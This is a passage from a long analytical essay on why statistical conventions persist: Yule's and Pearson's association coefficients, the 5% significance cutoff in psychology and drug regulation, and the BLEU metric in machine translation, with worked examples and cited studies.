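- **Why did Yule prefer a coefficient that ignores the share vaccinated?** His reason was a good one for the data he had in mind. His lack of a eugenic programme left him free to follow it but did not supply it.

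Under this division, reasons and interests compete as explanations less often than the debate about MacKenzie assumed. Pearson's interest determined which question he asked of a table, and given that question, his choice of coefficient was sensible. The claim about class has no comparable contrast to support it. Defending it would require saying what Pearson would have done if he had come from a different class, and nobody has evidence about that.

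### What became of the coefficients

The dispute ended without agreement, and all three coefficients, or close relatives of them, are still in use. Psychologists took up the tetrachoric coefficient for test questions, where a right or wrong answer can plausibly reflect a continuous ability, and by 1933 they had printed diagrams to avoid the calculation. An extension, the polychoric coefficient, handles questions with more than two answers. Geneticists use a similar model for diseases that appear once a hidden liability passes a threshold. Pearson's assumption has some support in these cases, though it can still fail.

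Phi became a standard textbook measure of association for attributes that really have only two values. For a fourfold table, the statistic in Pearson's chi-squared test of independence equals the number of observations times phi squared. Machine learning researchers call phi the Matthews correlation coefficient and use it to score classifiers like the filters described earlier.

Researchers seldom report *Q*, but the ratio it is calculated from, *ad*/*bc*, is very common in medicine and is now called the odds ratio (OR). For Sheffield the odds ratio is 19.5, and *Q* = (OR − 1)/(OR + 1). Medical researchers value the odds ratio for the property Yule stressed. When they compare people who have a disease with people who don't, they choose how many of each to recruit, and their choice does not systematically change the odds ratio.

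The epistemic account would predict this division of uses over the long run, since each measure survived mainly where its assumptions are reasonable. The division doesn't show that the same account explains the choices of 1900, when Pearson used one coefficient for data on horses, eyes and smallpox. *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that remnants of eugenic influence persist in correlation and related measures of association. The history of the tetrachoric coefficient makes it credible that eugenics influenced its origin. Whether the coefficient misleads a psychologist today depends on the test scores. Whenever the data have more than two categories, the psychologist can still use Yule's check, which is to move the dividing line and see whether the answer changes.

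## The 5 per cent significance level in psychology and drug approval

When Yule answered Greenwood, he separated the size of an association from the evidence that it is real. The most common metric for that evidence is the p-value, which psychologists and drug regulators usually compare with the same 5% cutoff. The cutoff is easier to justify for drugs, because a failed drug trial costs a company tens of millions of dollars, while a failed psychology experiment costs very little.

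### What a p-value measures

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if a stated hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, is true. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect. Suppose 20 patients try an old painkiller and a new one, and 15 prefer the new one. If the two drugs were equally good, the probability that 15 or more patients would prefer the new one is 2.1%. For 14 or more, it is 5.8%. Under the 5% convention, the result is "statistically significant" if 15 patients prefer the new drug, but not if only 14 do.

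A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their tests have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they detect 80 of the 100 real effects. At the 5% level, they also get significant results for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. So 45 of their 125 significant results, or 36%, are wrong. With only 24% power, 45 of 69 would be wrong, or 65%.

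Even people who teach statistics often misinterpret a significant result. *Mindless statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2004) describes a survey by Haller and Krauss of 113 teachers and students in the psychology departments of six German universities. They marked six interpretations of a significant result as true or false, and all six were false. Every student accepted at least one, as did 80% of those who taught statistics and 90% of the other teachers. The most common mistake, which about 70% made, was to think that the result gives the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is an error.

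### Two theories in one procedure

The procedure psychologists learn combines two theories whose inventors disagreed bitterly. R. A. Fisher tested a single null hypothesis without specifying an alternative. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), he called 5% a usual and convenient standard and said experimenters were prepared to ignore results that failed to reach it. By 1956 he had changed his mind and wrote that no scientist uses a fixed significance level in all circumstances. He wanted researchers to report the exact p-value without a yes-or-no verdict.

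Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl Pearson's son, wanted a verdict but thought its threshold should depend on the consequences of mistakes. Their method compares two specific hypotheses. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses an acceptable rate for each kind of error and calculates the sample size from those rates. Gigerenzer's example is a maker of metal plates for medical instruments, who checks each day whether the plates are 8 mm wide, as they should be, or a dangerous 10 mm. A missed fault could injure a patient, while a false alarm only stops production, so she accepts a false alarm on one good day in ten but a miss on only one bad day in a thousand. Her choice of error rates plays the same role as the number *c* in the chatbot filter example.

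Textbook writers merged these theories into what Gigerenzer calls the "null ritual". The researcher sets up a null hypothesis of no difference, rejects it if *p* is below 5%, treats the rejection as support for their own theory, and does this every time. The single null hypothesis comes from Fisher and the yes-or-no decision from Neyman and Pearson. The merged procedure leaves out the calculation of the harm that wrong decisions would do, which had justified the yes-or-no decision, and Fisher's later insistence on judgement. Students seldom learned that there had been two theories, because textbooks usually presented the method as simply statistics, without naming the people behind it.

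### How psychology adopted the test

Significance testing spread through psychology within about a generation. In a study published in 2000, Hubbard and Ryan sampled twelve journals of the American Psychological Association and found that fewer than a fifth of empirical articles used significance tests before 1930, while more than nine tenths did by the 1970s. Their use grew fastest between 1940 and 1955. Theodore Sterling found tests in 294 of 362 articles from four psychology journals in 1955 and 1956, and 286 of those 294 rejected the null hypothesis.

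That success rate lasted. *Publication Bias Against Null Results* (Hubbard and Armstrong, 1997) cites a 1995 count by Sterling and two colleagues, in which 95.6% of psychology papers with significance tests rejected the null hypothesis, compared with 85.4% in medical journals. Psychologists probably could not have achieved this without discarding their failures. Even if every hypothesis they tested were true, tests with 80% power would reject the null hypothesis only 80% of the time. The failures would often have been informative. Hubbard and Armstrong calculated that the few null results in three marketing journals came from tests with 89% power to detect medium-sized effects, so a reader could have concluded that effects of that size were unlikely.

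Gigerenzer attributes the ritual to nearly everyone in the profession having a use for a mechanical rule. Arthur Melton, editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, made clear in a 1962 editorial that he wanted p-values below 1%. The number of psychologists and manuscripts was growing rapidly, and a small p-value gave him a quick way to sort submissions. Students wanted to satisfy their advisers, and young researchers needed publications to get tenure. A textbook author told Gigerenzer that his publisher had demanded a single recipe and made him remove a chapter on Bayesian statistics, which he privately believed in. In 1974 the American Psychological Association advised authors in its manual to treat the results section "like an income tax return".

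Melton's editorial and the manual are good evidence because they show what authors had to do at the time. The story about the textbook author is weaker, since he is anonymous and was excusing himself. Gigerenzer also claims, by analogy with compulsive hand-washing, that researchers use the ritual to calm an unconscious conflict between the rival theories. Pressure from editors and employers can explain most of the behaviour without such a conflict. That pressure also fits Porter's view that distrust leads to rigid rules, if editors relied on the cutoff because they couldn't judge so many strangers' work individually.

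Geoffrey Loftus, who edited *Memory & Cognition* from 1994 to 1997, tried to reverse the habit by asking authors for graphs with error bars in place of routine tests. Under his predecessor, 53% of articles had relied exclusively on the null ritual. The share fell to 32% under Loftus, then rose to 55% by 2000 under a successor who didn't mention the matter. Only 6% of the articles Loftus published followed his advice completely and left out the tests. He estimated that he had asked for about 300 confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for an effect, and had calculated about 100 of them himself because authors did not know how.

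The incentive account predicts both the fall and the recovery, since one editor changed what the journal rewarded and the next dropped the change. But most authors kept using significance tests even when the editor had invited them to stop, partly because they lacked training. Another possible reason, under the coordination account, is that they also wrote for other journals, and for readers and hiring committees who expected a p-value.

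### Selection without cheating

Poor methods could also persist even if nobody responded to incentives. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories whose members never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead. The laboratories differ in effort, the care they take to avoid false positives, which is scored from 1 to 100. More careful laboratories finish fewer studies. A tenth of the new hypotheses tested in the simulation are true, and laboratories can publish positive results on new hypotheses but not negative ones.

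The laboratories start with a power of 80% and an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. The formulas in the model show what a laboratory gains by being less careful when its power stays the same:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study in a round | False positive rate | Publishable results per 100 rounds | Share of these that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
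| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory in the table publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It saves some time on each study, but most of its advantage comes from false positives, which it can publish as easily as true ones.

After every round, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one that has earned the most from its publications founds a new laboratory, which copies its methods with occasional small random changes. Over a million rounds, average effort fell to a low level and the share of false discoveries rose. In another version, where effort was fixed and power could change, laboratories ended up with methods that confirmed every hypothesis they tested.

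Smaldino and McElreath then checked whether replication, in which a laboratory repeats a published study, would prevent this. They set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times what the original publication had earned, and allowed every replication to be published. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when they forced half of all studies to be replications. A simpler simulation without inheritance suggested why. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better than careless ones on average, but the highest earners were still careless laboratories that had been lucky enough not to be caught. These few matter more than the average because the top earner in each sample founds the next laboratory. The result therefore depends on how strongly a field rewards its top performers, and a field that gave jobs to everyone with a decent record would be under less pressure to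 reduce effort.

The empirical evidence in the paper is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and did not rise, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had published a much-cited complaint about low power in 1962. This counts against the epistemic account, because researchers had known the argument for decades without acting on it. But methods get worse in the simulation, whereas power stayed flat, which could equally reflect inertia. Hiring data support the mechanism better. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research organisation CNRS in 2013 had 22 publications on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

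The model also doesn't explain why the cutoff is 5%. Its laboratories don't choose a significance level, and it would work the same way if Fisher had proposed 4% or 7%. A real laboratory could follow the same path while reporting *p* < 0.05 in every paper, for example by trying several analyses and publishing the one that gave a significant result. So the model can explain how a cutoff stays in use after it has stopped limiting errors to 5%.

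### A cutoff that deters useless drugs

Economists have found a better argument for a fixed cutoff in drug approval. Tetenov's *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) models a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does and profits from approval even if the drug is useless. The regulator first announces what trial result it will accept. The company then decides whether to pay for a trial, and the regulator approves the drug if the result meets that standard.

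Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion in profit. If a useless drug has a 10% chance of passing, the company can expect $100 million from a $50 million trial, so it is worth trying. With a 4% chance it can expect only $40 million and stays away. It breaks even at 5%, which is the trial cost divided by the profit:

cutoff = *c* / *b* = $50 million / $1 billion = 5%

Suppose approval would bring a company $1 billion in profit. If its drug works and has an 80% chance of passing, the company can expect $800 million, so it runs the trial. A company whose drug is useless doesn't run one, because its chance of passing is too small to justify the cost. The cutoff therefore separates good drugs from bad ones before anyone collects data. A stricter cutoff would reject more good drugs without deterring any more useless ones.

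Tetenov's *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014) points out that ordinary decision theory doesn't lead to a 5% cutoff. If a regulator only wanted to choose the better treatment, and weighed harm from wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally, it should approve whichever treatment did better in the trial, even by a small margin, which amounts to a cutoff of 50%. To get 5%, the regulator would have to weigh harm from wrong approvals 102 times as heavily. The strictness makes more sense if a lax rule would attract applications for bad drugs.

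The argument is strongest when the supply of bad ideas is practically unlimited. The regulator can't easily check whether this is true, because companies that the rule deters never apply. A regulator that expects a smaller share of ideas to be bad would choose a less strict cutoff, accepting a few slightly harmful drugs to approve more good ones. As its estimate of that share approaches 100%, its best cutoff approaches *c* / *b*.

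The ratio of trial cost to profit varies widely between drugs. Tetenov's *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), a set of lecture slides, divides the average cost of trials in Phase III, the last stage before approval ($119.2 million), by average profit ($802 million) to get a cutoff of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times the average, so their cutoff would be 2.7%. These cutoffs are rough because the $802 million is actually average spending on research and development, which an earlier study had found to be about equal to profit. Filter's *FDA Drops Drug-Approval Standard From Two Controlled Trials to One* (2026) quotes estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial, the kind that decides approval. For a drug worth $1 billion, that implies a cutoff of 3% to 15%.

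So the model justifies announcing a strict cutoff in advance, but not using the same 5% for every drug. It also can't explain why regulators adopted 5%, since they were using it long before anyone wrote the model down. They may have had a similar idea informally, or they may have adopted a number that statisticians already used. Using the same cutoff for every drug also prevents companies from arguing for a more lenient one.

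### When repeated tries are cheap

The model's cutoff is based on one try per payment. If a company with a useless drug makes five independent tries at the 5% level, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Whether this makes the cutoff ineffective depends on how much the extra tries cost. The table uses the same $1 billion drug and assumes one success is enough for approval.

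| What the company does | Cost | Chance of a false success | Expected revenue | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, one test | $50 million | 5% | $50 million | 0 |
| Five full trials | $250 million | 23% | $226 million | −$24 million |
| One trial, five tests on its data | about $50 million | 23% | $226 million | $176 million |

Running five full trials loses money. Tetenov makes the general point that if a gamble isn't profitable once, repeating it isn't either. Even a company that stopped at its first success would only break even. The cutoff fails when the company can run one trial and test five outcomes or groups of patients at almost no extra cost. The regulator would then have to lower the cutoff for each test to about 1% to bring the total chance of a false success back to 5%.

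Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, work out how strict the regulator should be between these extremes. In their model, each positive finding has its own reward, such as approval for one group of patients. If the study costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, the cutoff for each test should be the original one divided by the number of tests, which is the Bonferroni correction. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is necessary. Using published data on the costs of clinical trials, they calculate that a 5% cutoff should become 3.2% for two tests and 2.6% for three, and should never fall below 1.4%. The Bonferroni correction gives 2.5% and 1.7%, and approaches zero as tests are added.

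These calculations only work if the regulator knows how many tests the company ran. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can usually find out, because companies have to register most trials and their main outcomes in advance. A journal editor often can't, because a psychologist who measures several outcomes, or analyses one outcome in several ways, can report only the significant result. Each extra attempt may take an afternoon, so dividing its cost by the reward gives a cutoff close to zero, and no level that psychologists have seriously proposed would deter them.

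Tetenov defends a fixed cutoff, while Smaldino and McElreath describe how research gets worse under one. Their arguments are compatible because they concern different conditions. Tetenov's regulator chooses the rule, sees each attempt and makes companies pay for it. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, nobody chooses the rule for the good of the field, and laboratories that produce false positives with little effort become more common. A 5% cutoff can therefore be reasonable for a $50 million drug trial and nearly useless for a laboratory experiment with 20 undergraduates.

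The two arguments also lead to different reforms. If psychology journals published null results as readily as positive ones, careless laboratories would lose most of their advantage. Some journals now do this by accepting a study before the researchers collect the data. For drugs, the model implies that regulators should tighten the cutoff when trials become cheaper or profits larger. If they keep it at 5% regardless, convention probably explains the number, rather than deterrence.

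### Attempts to change the rule

Psychologists have argued for decades about banning significance tests. *Significance Testing in Psychological Research*, from 1997, reviewed the criticism and recommended leaving the choice to each investigator. In 2015, the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values and confidence intervals. Ronald Fricker and colleagues later read the articles it published in 2016 and found authors claiming more than their data supported. A ban removes a bad filter, but authors still want to report discoveries, so readers have less protection against chance results unless another filter replaces it.

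The American Statistical Association said in a March 2016 statement that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. A few months later, Smaldino and McElreath were pessimistic about such guidelines because statisticians had been issuing them for decades with little effect. A 2019 editorial in one of the association's journals asked researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant", but in 2021 a task force appointed by the association's president defended properly applied significance tests.

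A third proposal keeps the cutoff but makes it stricter. In 2017 Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues suggested 0.5% (*p* < 0.005) for claims of new discoveries. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, this would reduce the false positives from 45 to 4 or 5. If psychologists kept their power at 80%, only about 5% of significant results would be false instead of 36%, but they would need samples about 70% larger. With the old sample sizes, they would detect only about 50 of the 100 real effects. Critics replied that researchers should justify a level for each study, much as Neyman and Pearson had wanted. Smaldino and McElreath object to stricter standards in general, arguing that researchers can still get around them and will have reason to as long as careers depend on publications.

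Despite these proposals, psychologists in 2026 still normally use 5%. Economists have changed their practice more, but only in marginal ways. *Statistical significance, p values, and the reporting of uncertainty* (Imbens, 2021) reports that some journals had begun to remove significance markers, or even the tests themselves, from articles. Viviano and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers in five leading economics journals that make some adjustment for multiple tests rose from 0% in 2010 to 39% in 2020. These adjustments make the cutoff harder to exploit but still rely on one.

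Drug regulation is changing faster, mostly in the number of trials required. The FDA's standard since the 1960s had been two successful pivotal trials, though according to BioPharma Dive many recent drugs reached the market with one because of a 1997 change in the law. In February 2026, Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, made a single trial the default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They argued that two trials were never a foolproof standard and that the agency could now examine each trial more closely. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

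In Tetenov's arithmetic, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in a trial, because trials usually apply the 5% level to differences in both directions. On average, it would pass a single trial once in 40 attempts and two in a row once in 1,600. If a trial costs $50 million and only one is required, testing a useless drug is profitable on average when approval is worth more than $2 billion, which a very successful drug can earn. Requiring two trials raises that threshold to about $82 billion, assuming the company runs the second only after the first succeeds.

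This probably overstates the danger. The 1997 law requires confirmative evidence alongside a single trial, such as results from related drugs or an understanding of how the drug works, and a useless drug may not have any. Companies also have to pay for earlier trials. The claim that testing useless cancer drugs would be profitable drew a reply in The Cancer Letter, which used the example of 400 such drugs. At the reply's prices, 360 would fail in Phase II at a cost of $1.8 billion, and the other 40 would go through Phase III for $880 million and produce one false success, for a total of about $2.7 billion. Still, dropping the second trial makes the cutoff in the first more important, along with any rule about how many outcomes a company may test in it.

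The FDA is also becoming more open to methods that don't use p-values. In January 2026 it published draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, on using Bayesian statistics for the main analysis of a trial. A Bayesian analysis combines the trial data with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that a drug works, which many people wrongly think a p-value provides. The agency still has to set a threshold for how high that probability must be, so the guidance includes advice on choosing criteria for success.

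## BLEU in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have used BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") for more than two decades despite well-known objections, much as psychologists have kept the 5% cutoff. The metric scores a computer's translation by how much of its wording also appears in human translations of the same text. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, presented it as a quick and inexpensive alternative to human evaluation, which could take months. Speed and low cost were good reasons to propose BLEU, but they don't fully explain why so few researchers later moved to better metrics.

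### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU is based on the share of n-grams (sequences of *n* words) in a machine translation that also occur in a professional reference translation. According to *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, the sequences are typically up to four words long. Papineni (2002) explains that single-word matches account for adequacy (whether the content comes across) and longer matches for fluency.

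Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the plan on Monday morning" and a system produces "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday".

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 2 words | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 words | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 words | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The geometric mean of the four precisions (the fourth root of their product) is 0.49. But precision alone would favour very short outputs. The fragment "The committee rejected the" has a precision of 1 at every length, although half the sentence is missing. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, which Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) describe as an alternative to measuring recall. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the formula is:

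BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if *c* ≥ *r*, and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) if *c* < *r*

The output has 7 words and the reference has 8, so the penalty is 0.87 and BLEU is 0.87 × 0.49 = 0.42. Researchers usually multiply this by 100 and report 42. The four-word fragment would score 37.

Repeating a correct word doesn't help either, because each word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. In an example from Song and colleagues, every word of a poor eight-word translation has a match in the reference. Counting the repeats of "there" and "is" as errors lowers its single-word precision from 8/8 to 4/8.

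Two other translations of the committee sentence show what BLEU can miss:

| Output | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The committee rejected the proposal on Monday | 42 |
| The committee accepted the plan on Monday morning | 59 |
| On Monday morning the committee turned down the proposal | 0 |

The translation with the opposite meaning scores highest. The most faithful one scores 0, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference and one zero precision makes the whole product zero. BLEU reduces this problem by adding up matches over a whole test set before calculating the precisions, and by allowing several references for each sentence. If a second reference matched the third version exactly, that version would score 100. With enough sentences and references, differences in wording may roughly cancel out between similar systems, but not necessarily between systems that phrase things differently.

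### What the funder wanted

Machine translation had disappointed its sponsors before. Church and Rau (1995), in *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing*, describe a boom that began with a public demonstration in 1954 and ended in 1966 with discouraging findings from ALPAC, a US government advisory committee. John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who chaired it, later accused speech recognition researchers of attracting money through "glamour" and "deceit". According to the linguist Mark Liberman, there was no US funding for research on machine translation or speech recognition from 1975 to 1986.

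Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), then restarted it. In *Emerging trends* (2017), the computational linguist Kenneth Church writes that Wayne's emphasis on evaluation protected sponsors against glamour and deceit. Church believes no other sort of programme could have been funded in America at the time. Research groups worked on the same data, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral agency, tested their systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that DARPA had the authority and money to make this the norm in AI research.

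This closely matches Porter's outside-pressure account. Sponsors no longer trusted researchers' descriptions of their own success, so Wayne offered them a procedure that didn't depend on that trust. He could also show them charts of error rates falling year after year. Church and Liberman aren't neutral, since both worked in the field that Wayne rescued, but the sequence of events supports their account.

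DARPA's interest explains why researchers had to report comparable numbers, but not why they reported BLEU, which IBM researchers invented about 15 years after Wayne's programme began.

### What the researchers wanted

Many researchers disliked the new regime at first. Liberman recalls them comparing it to being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. But they had their own reasons to want shared tests. The report of a 1988 *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1989) said there was little agreement on test data, and that even groups that evaluated their own systems could often compare them only with earlier versions. A US Air Force laboratory published the report, so it doesn't show what researchers would have wanted without military sponsors.

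Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe the field before shared tests in less flattering terms. Reviewers graded papers from their own school of thought high and others low. Researchers declared problems solved at the end of each grant and promised something more ambitious in the next proposal. In the 1980s, when Church was about to write a paper on identifying parts of speech, people told him that the problem had already been solved, along with the rest of syntax. A common metric made such claims harder to sustain, and newcomers could get published because of their results.

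Researchers also found that they could use the tests to improve their systems, and those who had objected to an official test twice a year began to test themselves every hour. Many groups took part without any DARPA funding, perhaps for the feedback or the prestige, or because everyone they wanted to be compared with was taking part.

Speech recognition was easier to test hourly than translation, because a recording has more or less one correct transcript and a computer can count the wrong words. Researchers needed people to judge translations, since a sentence can be translated well in many ways. According to Papineni and colleagues, human evaluation required labour that could not be reused, while BLEU cost little per additional run, worked for any language and correlated highly with human judgement.

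According to a 2002 account by NIST's George Doddington, IBM researchers presented BLEU at a meeting of a DARPA programme in July 2001 and showed that its scores correlated strongly with human judgements. DARPA then commissioned NIST to build an evaluation tool based on BLEU, which became the programme's main measure for translation. BLEU was therefore validated before it was adopted, as the epistemic account requires, but the validation study was small. The original paper compared human ratings with BLEU scores for five sets of translations from Chinese, two of them by human translators. A metric could easily separate human translations from the machine translations of 2001 and still be unable to rank two good machine translation systems.

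### Agreement with human judgement

Later studies found that BLEU's accuracy depended on what researchers were comparing. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed that BLEU underrated Systran, a translation system built on hand-written rules, relative to statistical systems that human judges liked less. IBM's researchers had pioneered the statistical approach, which learns from the word sequences in existing translations. Like Pearson's attachment to correlation, this may have been a prior commitment, one that made n-gram overlap seem natural to them. But they also justified BLEU with a practical reason and a test result, and this evidence doesn't show that they chose it to favour their own kind of system.

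Ehud Reiter's 2018 review collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose, diagnosing translation systems during development, but not for judging individual texts, evaluating tasks other than translation, or testing scientific hypotheses. *Bleu*, by Papineni and colleagues, won a test-of-time award that same year, according to the ACL Anthology. The award is compatible with Reiter's conclusion, since a metric can be very useful for developing systems and still provide weak evidence in a published comparison.

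Researchers nevertheless relied on BLEU for published comparisons. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from leading language conferences between 2010 and 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these papers, 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% used no other metric and no human judges. The share that relied on BLEU alone was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU, but 89% of these never appeared at these conferences in any translation paper except the one that proposed them.

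The choice of metric could change which system ranked first. Marie and colleagues used BLEU and chrF, a metric based on character sequences, to rescore systems from the 2020 competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. In Japanese to English, the NiuTrans system led by a statistically significant 1.1 points on BLEU but came a close second on chrF to a system from Tohoku University and two partners. In Chinese to English, WeChat's system was first on BLEU but outside the top five on chrF. For both language pairs, human judges ranked the system that scored highest on chrF first. Two cases are too few to establish that chrF is generally better, although other studies also found that it agreed with human judgement more closely than BLEU did.

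### How comparable the scores were

Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using BLEU to compare their results with earlier work, or because they found a difference in BLEU easier to interpret than one in an unfamiliar metric. Some reviewers insisted on it. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric, METEOR, but not BLEU.

BLEU scores from different papers were often less comparable than authors assumed. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their systems with scores copied from earlier papers. But BLEU scores depend on how researchers prepare the text, such as whether they separate punctuation from words or convert capitals to lower case. Marie and colleagues scored the same Japanese-to-English output in several common ways and got values from 25.5 to 27.8. A researcher could therefore appear to beat an identical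 system by 2.3 points, more than twice NiuTrans's lead. The tool SacreBLEU has standardised these settings since 2018, but many authors still didn't use it in 2020.

The share of papers that tested whether a difference in scores was statistically significant never exceeded 65% in any year, and it fell sharply after 2016. Many authors judged a difference by its size alone. To show the risk of this, Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in the Tohoku output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell by 6.8 points, mainly because the output became so long, but the difference was not statistically significant.

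These findings fit poorly with a purely rational version of the coordination account. If researchers kept BLEU to keep results comparable, they should have wanted to make their own scores comparable. Many seem instead to have valued the appearance of a comparison, which was enough to satisfy reviewers.

### A model of why researchers stay

Still, a simple model shows how a worse metric could survive even among researchers who all know that a better one exists. Suppose the value of a metric to a researcher is its validity, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus the share of colleagues who use it. The old metric has a validity of 0.4 and the new one 0.7. If a share *s* of researchers uses the old metric and the rest use the new one, the values are:

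old metric: 0.4 + *s*

new metric: 0.7 + (1 − *s*)

Staying with the old metric pays when 0.4 + *s* is greater than 1.7 − *s*, which means when *s* is above 0.65.

| Share using the old metric | Value of the old metric | Value of the new metric | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.40 | 0.70 | Old |
| 70% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Old |
| 65% | 1.05 | 1.05 | Either |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.10 | New |
| 0% | 0.40 | 1.70 | New |

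If all researchers used the new metric, each would get 1.70 instead of 1.40, but a researcher who switched alone would get only 0.70. If 30% switched together, each of them would still gain by switching back, but if 40% did, the rest would gain by joining them.

Inventing a better metric doesn't help much in this model. The tipping point is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the difference in validity. Even a perfect metric, with a validity of 1, would only raise it to 80%, so a fifth of the field would still have to move together. This could explain why the 108 metrics researchers proposed had so little effect. It also suggests that the organiser of a shared test has more influence than an inventor, because the organiser can move many people at once, as DARPA and NIST did when they adopted BLEU.

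The result depends on how much researchers value comparability. In the model, having all colleagues agree on a metric is worth as much as going from the lowest possible validity to the highest. If agreement were worth less than 0.3 on the same scale, a researcher would gain by switching even if no one else did, and BLEU would have lost its users one by one. The value researchers place on comparability is hard to measure, so the model shows only that a field can get stuck in this way.

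A more serious problem with the model is that researchers can report both metrics. They could then still compare their results with those of BLEU users while gaining the validity of the new metric. This takes little extra work, since SacreBLEU also calculates chrF. The model can explain why researchers didn't drop BLEU, but not why most of them reported nothing else. Incentives explain that better, because reviewers seldom demanded a second metric, and a researcher who added one risked getting a result that contradicted the first.

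### The move to learned metrics

Since about 2020, researchers have had a stronger alternative in learned metrics, of which COMET is the best known. These are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, so they can recognise a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. The 2022 report on WMT's annual comparison of metrics, whose title includes the words "Stop Using BLEU", found that learned metrics agreed with human judges much better than BLEU did.

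In 2024 and 2025, WMT's organisers used learned metrics for their preliminary rankings of translation systems and human judges for the official ones. They warned that the preliminary rankings could favour systems that use similar metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. This is another example of Goodhart's law. BLEU is less vulnerable in one respect, because a system can't calculate its BLEU score without the reference translation.

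Outside the competitions, the change is harder to measure because the counts by Marie and colleagues end in 2020. Papers now commonly report COMET alongside BLEU, so it is clearer that BLEU has lost its monopoly than that fewer papers use it. This gradual change fits the version of the model in which researchers can report both metrics. It also fits the epistemic account, although evidence against BLEU had been accumulating since 2006.

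### What practitioners say

Researchers' own explanations give some evidence that convention plays a role. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who work on text-generating systems and surveyed 61. Asked to rank the considerations that guide their evaluations, 55% of survey participants put existing standards and practices in their top three, compared with 36% for the availability of datasets and metrics and 29% for maintaining performance in deployed systems.

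Existing standards were a top consideration for 67% of academics and 43% of other participants. Performance in deployed systems was a top consideration for 12% of academics and 46% of the others. The incentive account predicts these differences, since academics depend more on publications and companies depend more on products that work. With about 30 people in each group, the first gap could be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be. Zhou and colleagues warn that their participants, whom they found through contacts and social media, may not represent the field.

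Although 85% of participants always or often used automatic metrics, only half agreed that they were a reliable way to assess a system. One interviewee would not approve a language model based on a good BLEU score alone. Others had used BLEU for tasks it was not designed for, and 57% of participants said they always or often used metrics developed for another task.

Most participants also used some form of human evaluation, which should catch a metric's mistakes. But 47% of those who paid crowdworkers to judge outputs said they always or often did so only for systems that had already scored well on automatic metrics. Crowdworkers would then not see a system that BLEU had wrongly ranked low.

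Published justifications for metrics are even less informative. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) read 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions. The tasks involved sorting texts into categories, so the metrics being justified did not include BLEU. About 11% of the papers gave a sensible argument for their metric, 14% gave a weak one, and 74% gave no argument or a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

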